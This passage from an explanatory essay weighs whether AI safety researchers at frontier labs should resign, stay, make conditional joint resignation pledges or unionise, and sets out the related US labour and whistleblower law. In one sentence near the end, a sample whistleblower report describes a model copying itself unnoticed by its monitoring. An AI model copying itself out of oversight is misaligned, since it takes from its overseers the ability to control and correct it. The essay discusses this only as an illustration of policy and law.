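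Mowshowitz also separates what the world should do from what any one person should do. Humanity may need, and can have, people working on both Plan A and Plan C, but that doesn't mean a given researcher should work on Plan C. Someone with a public reputation and a talent for explaining things might do more good by leaving, while a colleague who knows the monitoring system better than anyone might do more by staying.

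He writes in one heading that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's resignation is the best example, at least in terms of publicity. But Coxon's timing was lucky. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. The next person to resign can't count on the same attention, because resigning will no longer be novel. A researcher can also raise the alarm this way only once, and only after working at a well-known company.

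### A pause with a way back

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander criticised the weakest version of his opponents' idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its large training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too, but resumes if others don't follow. The company would move its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

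Alexander would rather the careful companies paused together. Irving thinks a company would find it no easier to promise "we will stop if they stop" than simply to stop, because it would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do.

A conditional pause can be undone, but a resignation usually can't, since the company may not take the person back and will have given their work to someone else. The closest an individual can come to a conditional pause is to ask for a transfer out of capabilities work. A pretraining researcher who moves to alignment slows the company a little and keeps their access and influence. If they move to product work, as some would in Irving's plan, they may still bring in the money that pays for the next model. A company can easily refuse one transfer request, but would find it much harder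 to refuse fifty from the same team.

Irving's point about evidence also applies to people. Someone who promises "I will leave if the company is no longer careful enough to make good use of its lead" has to make the same difficult judgment. People who stay because of Plan C will need to make it when they are busiest and know least about their rivals.

### Is Plan C just racing?

The sharpest moral criticism came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and says he has regarded Alexander as one of his heroes since his teens. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares Plan C to a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering. He thinks the two propose basically the same thing, though Alexander's plan sounds wise and reluctant by comparison. In both, the good people build a dangerous technology as fast as they can so that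 they have room to do good things before the bad people catch up.

Buterin bases his objection on a distinction Alexander drew in an essay in the 2010s between asymmetric weapons, which work better for whoever is right, and symmetric ones, which work equally well for everyone. Logical argument is asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because it is easier to argue for what is true. Buterin considers Plan C symmetric, like violence, since careless people can race just as well as careful ones. He also thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them. If the staff of every company believe their own company should win, all of them will race, and most of them will be wrong.

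He claims only medium confidence, and his argument does not show that the two plans are identical. Plan C requires the leading companies to stop near the end and use their lead to work on safety, which a company that only wants to win would not do. Until then, however, a company following Plan C and one that only wants to win behave in much the same way. A researcher at a careful company cannot tell from its present speed whether it will stop, and has to rely on what its leaders say or on whatever would force them to keep their word.

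Alexander replied that he too wants bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a pause by every government and his second is a pause by the careful companies, though he accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. But he does not think people whose bargaining has failed should press their own side to surrender. He compared his position to supporting the Democrats, whom he considers the lesser evil although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He also hates war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but would not want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.

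Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, reproduced that reply and answered it in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He imagines drug cartels in Mexico arming themselves to overthrow the government, while a second group arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. His last example is closer to a safety researcher's position. A rival company is building a doomsday device, and the researcher's own company decides to build one too because it considers its people more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

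Each set of comparisons assumes part of its conclusion. A Ukrainian victory would not in itself endanger everyone alive, and a nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy without anyone firing it, but Plan C ends with the release of a system that could be fatal whoever builds it. Pace puts the reader in charge of a government that can defeat both militias. AI researchers don't have that power and can only make it more likely that a government will use its own, so the argument again depends on p in the formula.

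### What they disagree about

Much of this dispute concerns facts that nobody knows yet. The most important fact for Plan C is how long a lead the careful companies will have. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead time to use, whereas Greenblatt's version of the plan assumed two to nine months. CA23 also says that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. But if the lead is only three weeks, a researcher who stays to make good use of it will have worked for years to gain three weeks of research.

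No one knows how long alignment would take, either. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If Lifland is right, Plan C could still be better than nothing, but it could not make superintelligence safe. He proposes that the United States pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. His proposal combines Alexander's Plan A with the kind of fallback that Alexander accuses his opponents of lacking.

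It also matters how quickly others would fill the gap. Anthropic warned in June that a company slowing down alone could reduce safety overall if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees, arguing in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that precautions are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, others would catch up and all of them would take more risks. He also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, so he defends Alexander's conclusion without sharing his fears. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this did not affect his views.

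If Anthropic paused development, its rivals might gain its customers, investors and many of its staff, but they gain almost nothing if one researcher leaves for a nonprofit. Arguments that a careful company must stay in the race therefore don't show that any particular person must stay at the company, unless so many people are deciding together that the company's position depends on them.

Finally, the two sides disagree about whether resignations bring a pause closer. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks resignations would make even Plan A less likely. This is probably the easiest of these questions to study, since researchers could ask legislators and voters what changed their minds. For now, both sides are extrapolating mainly from one very successful resignation.

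### Leaving together

A company can replace one researcher because the rest of the team is still there to cover the work for a few weeks, interview candidates and teach the new person how things are done. When most of a team leaves at once, few people are left to do this, and the company has to compete for many people with rare skills at the same time.

Safety researchers who quit together can deprive a company of far more work per person than those who quit alone. Suppose a company can hire and train ten safety researchers a month. If one leaves, it fills the gap in about three days and loses a day and a half of work on average. If 150 leave together, replacing them takes 15 months, the average post stays empty for seven and a half months, and the company loses about 94 person-years of work. That is 150 times as much work lost per person, even if all the researchers are equally talented.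 The difference could be larger in practice, because the people the company tries to hire may refuse for the same reasons that the others left.

A joint departure could avoid the replaceability problem because a large group can use up the company's supply of replacements, while a single researcher's departure barely affects it.

The example does not show that a large group of safety researchers should leave, because the 94 years of lost work would have been safety work. If the company still releases its models on schedule, the departure will have made them more dangerous. Safety staff can slow a company by leaving only if its own promises, its customers or the law keep it from releasing a model without them. A joint departure by pretraining researchers would slow the company directly, so safety staff who want to force a change have good reason to seek allies among those researchers, whose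 work worries them most.

Threatening to resign can achieve more than resigning, because if the threat succeeds, nobody has to leave. One way to organise it is a pledge in which each person promises to resign if, say, 100 colleagues make the same promise and the company refuses a particular demand. A trusted person, such as a lawyer, keeps the names secret until enough people have signed. This protects the first signers, who would otherwise risk their jobs without knowing whether anyone would join them. If the required number is too low, the company can ignore the threat, and if it is too high, the pledge may never take effect.

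The company also has to believe that the signatories would leave. OpenAI's staff had job offers from Microsoft when they demanded Altman's return. People who threaten to leave over safety may have no such offer and would lose any unvested shares. A foreign researcher on an H-1B, a common US work visa for skilled staff, generally has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. A fund for people who resign, or firm job offers from nonprofits, would make the threat more believable. Offers from LawZero could help even if few people accepted them.

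What staff demand matters as much as how many of them sign. If they demand only that the company "stop racing", it can announce that it has already slowed down. Staff could instead ask it to let outside auditors publish how far ahead it is, and to commit in writing to spending a given part of its lead on alignment. A threat of that kind would support Alexander's Plan C, which fails if careful companies keep racing when the time comes to stop, because their staff are among the few people who could prevent that. The threat would also partly supply what Buterin finds missing, a way to tell a company that intends to stop from one that only says so.

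### A union

Alexander's November case for a union is consistent with his opposition to mass resignations. Union members can threaten to leave while they continue to work. A union also lasts longer than a petition, so its members do not have to start organizing again if a company breaks a promise. Some employees have organized as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Without recognition from an employer, a group can agree on demands or collect pledges, but it cannot oblige the company to negotiate.

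Alexander relies on the bargaining power of AI researchers, but tech workers in general have been losing theirs. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), the organizer JS Tan dates the change to 2022. Until then, employees who disliked their treatment could easily find another job, so employers gave them generous perks and a lot of freedom. Then interest rates rose, companies became less willing to spend, and many set out to regain control over restless staff. Tan says they deliberately laid off people in particular roles, including AI ethics teams. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who co-wrote a book on organizing in the industry, say that AI has weakened tech workers further, and that they will find new sources of power only through struggles at work.

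The best AI researchers are still scarce, as Curi's account of OpenAI shows, so the general trend may not apply to them yet. It probably will if AI takes over more of their work. A company that needs 500 researchers to train its next model has to listen to them, but it could ignore most of them if 20 people and many AI agents were enough. If a union waits for the most dangerous moment to strike, the strike could therefore have no effect. This gives staff a reason to ask early for lasting commitments, such as the right of outside inspectors to enter the company.

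A union would also have to represent all its members, most of whom would not work on safety and could lose a lot of money in a strike that delayed a model. Safety researchers could form their own smaller union, whose members would agree more easily on what they wanted but would have much less power to stop work.

A union with members at several companies could slow them all at once, which no company can do alone. If researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all refused to begin training runs above a certain size, none of the three would fall behind the others. Benton warned that companies might break antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to hold back. American law generally exempts workers who act together to improve their own pay and conditions, but it is unclear whether that exemption would cover a joint refusal aimed at the companies' products, especially if executives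 helped to plan it. A refusal would also do nothing to slow companies in China.

### What the law protects

The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled for seven workers who had been fired for walking out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore. AI researchers who jointly demanded more time for safety tests, or a right to refuse certain tasks, could make a fair case that the Act protects them too.

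The Act excludes supervisors, so people who lead teams, as Hubinger and Marks do, would probably have no protection under it. The courts also exclude managers who help set company policy, and a company could try to apply this exception to an evaluator who has a say in which models it releases. The staff with the most influence over safety may therefore have the least protection if they join a protest.

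A second difficulty is what the protest is about. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their television station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over working conditions. A leaflet saying that a company's model could kill everyone looks like a similar attack on its product. Staff could argue that the model endangers them too, but that would be ambitious. They would be safer tying their criticism to their working conditions, for instance by objecting that managers had given them a week for tests that needed a month.

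A company must negotiate with a recognized union over pay, hours and conditions, but not over core business decisions, which would almost certainly include whether to train a more powerful model. The union can raise the subject, but it cannot lawfully make the whole agreement depend on it. It would have a stronger case for bargaining over protection for people who refuse work they consider dangerous, and perhaps over letting those who resign over safety keep some of their unvested shares.

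Employers generally may not dismiss people for joining a lawful strike over pay or conditions, but they may hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers go on a list and can return when suitable jobs open up. Strikers' jobs are therefore safest when the company cannot find anyone else to do the work.

Unlike labour law, which covers people who act together, whistleblower law can protect someone who acts alone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic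 risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on its response. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report. The ordinary standard requires proof only that this is more likely than not.

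SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An evaluator should qualify, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably would not. So the staff with the most bargaining power have the weakest whistleblower protection, which is another reason for the two groups to work together. The Act also does not protect posts on social media or interviews with journalists. The danger reported has to be specific, so "Our monitoring failed to notice the model copying itself, and we are releasing it on Monday" would be a much stronger report than "we are racing and nobody knows how to make this safe", although the second describes what most worried researchers object to.

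Other laws fill some of the gaps. A broader California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct to the authorities. Federal law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors, which could include false statements about safety. But these laws cover illegal conduct, and most of what critics call a reckless race is legal. A researcher with evidence of a specific danger can report it to the attorney general while still employed, with some protection, and decide later whether to resign. A researcher who objects to the race itself has to rely mainly on colleagues, savings and the prospect of another job.
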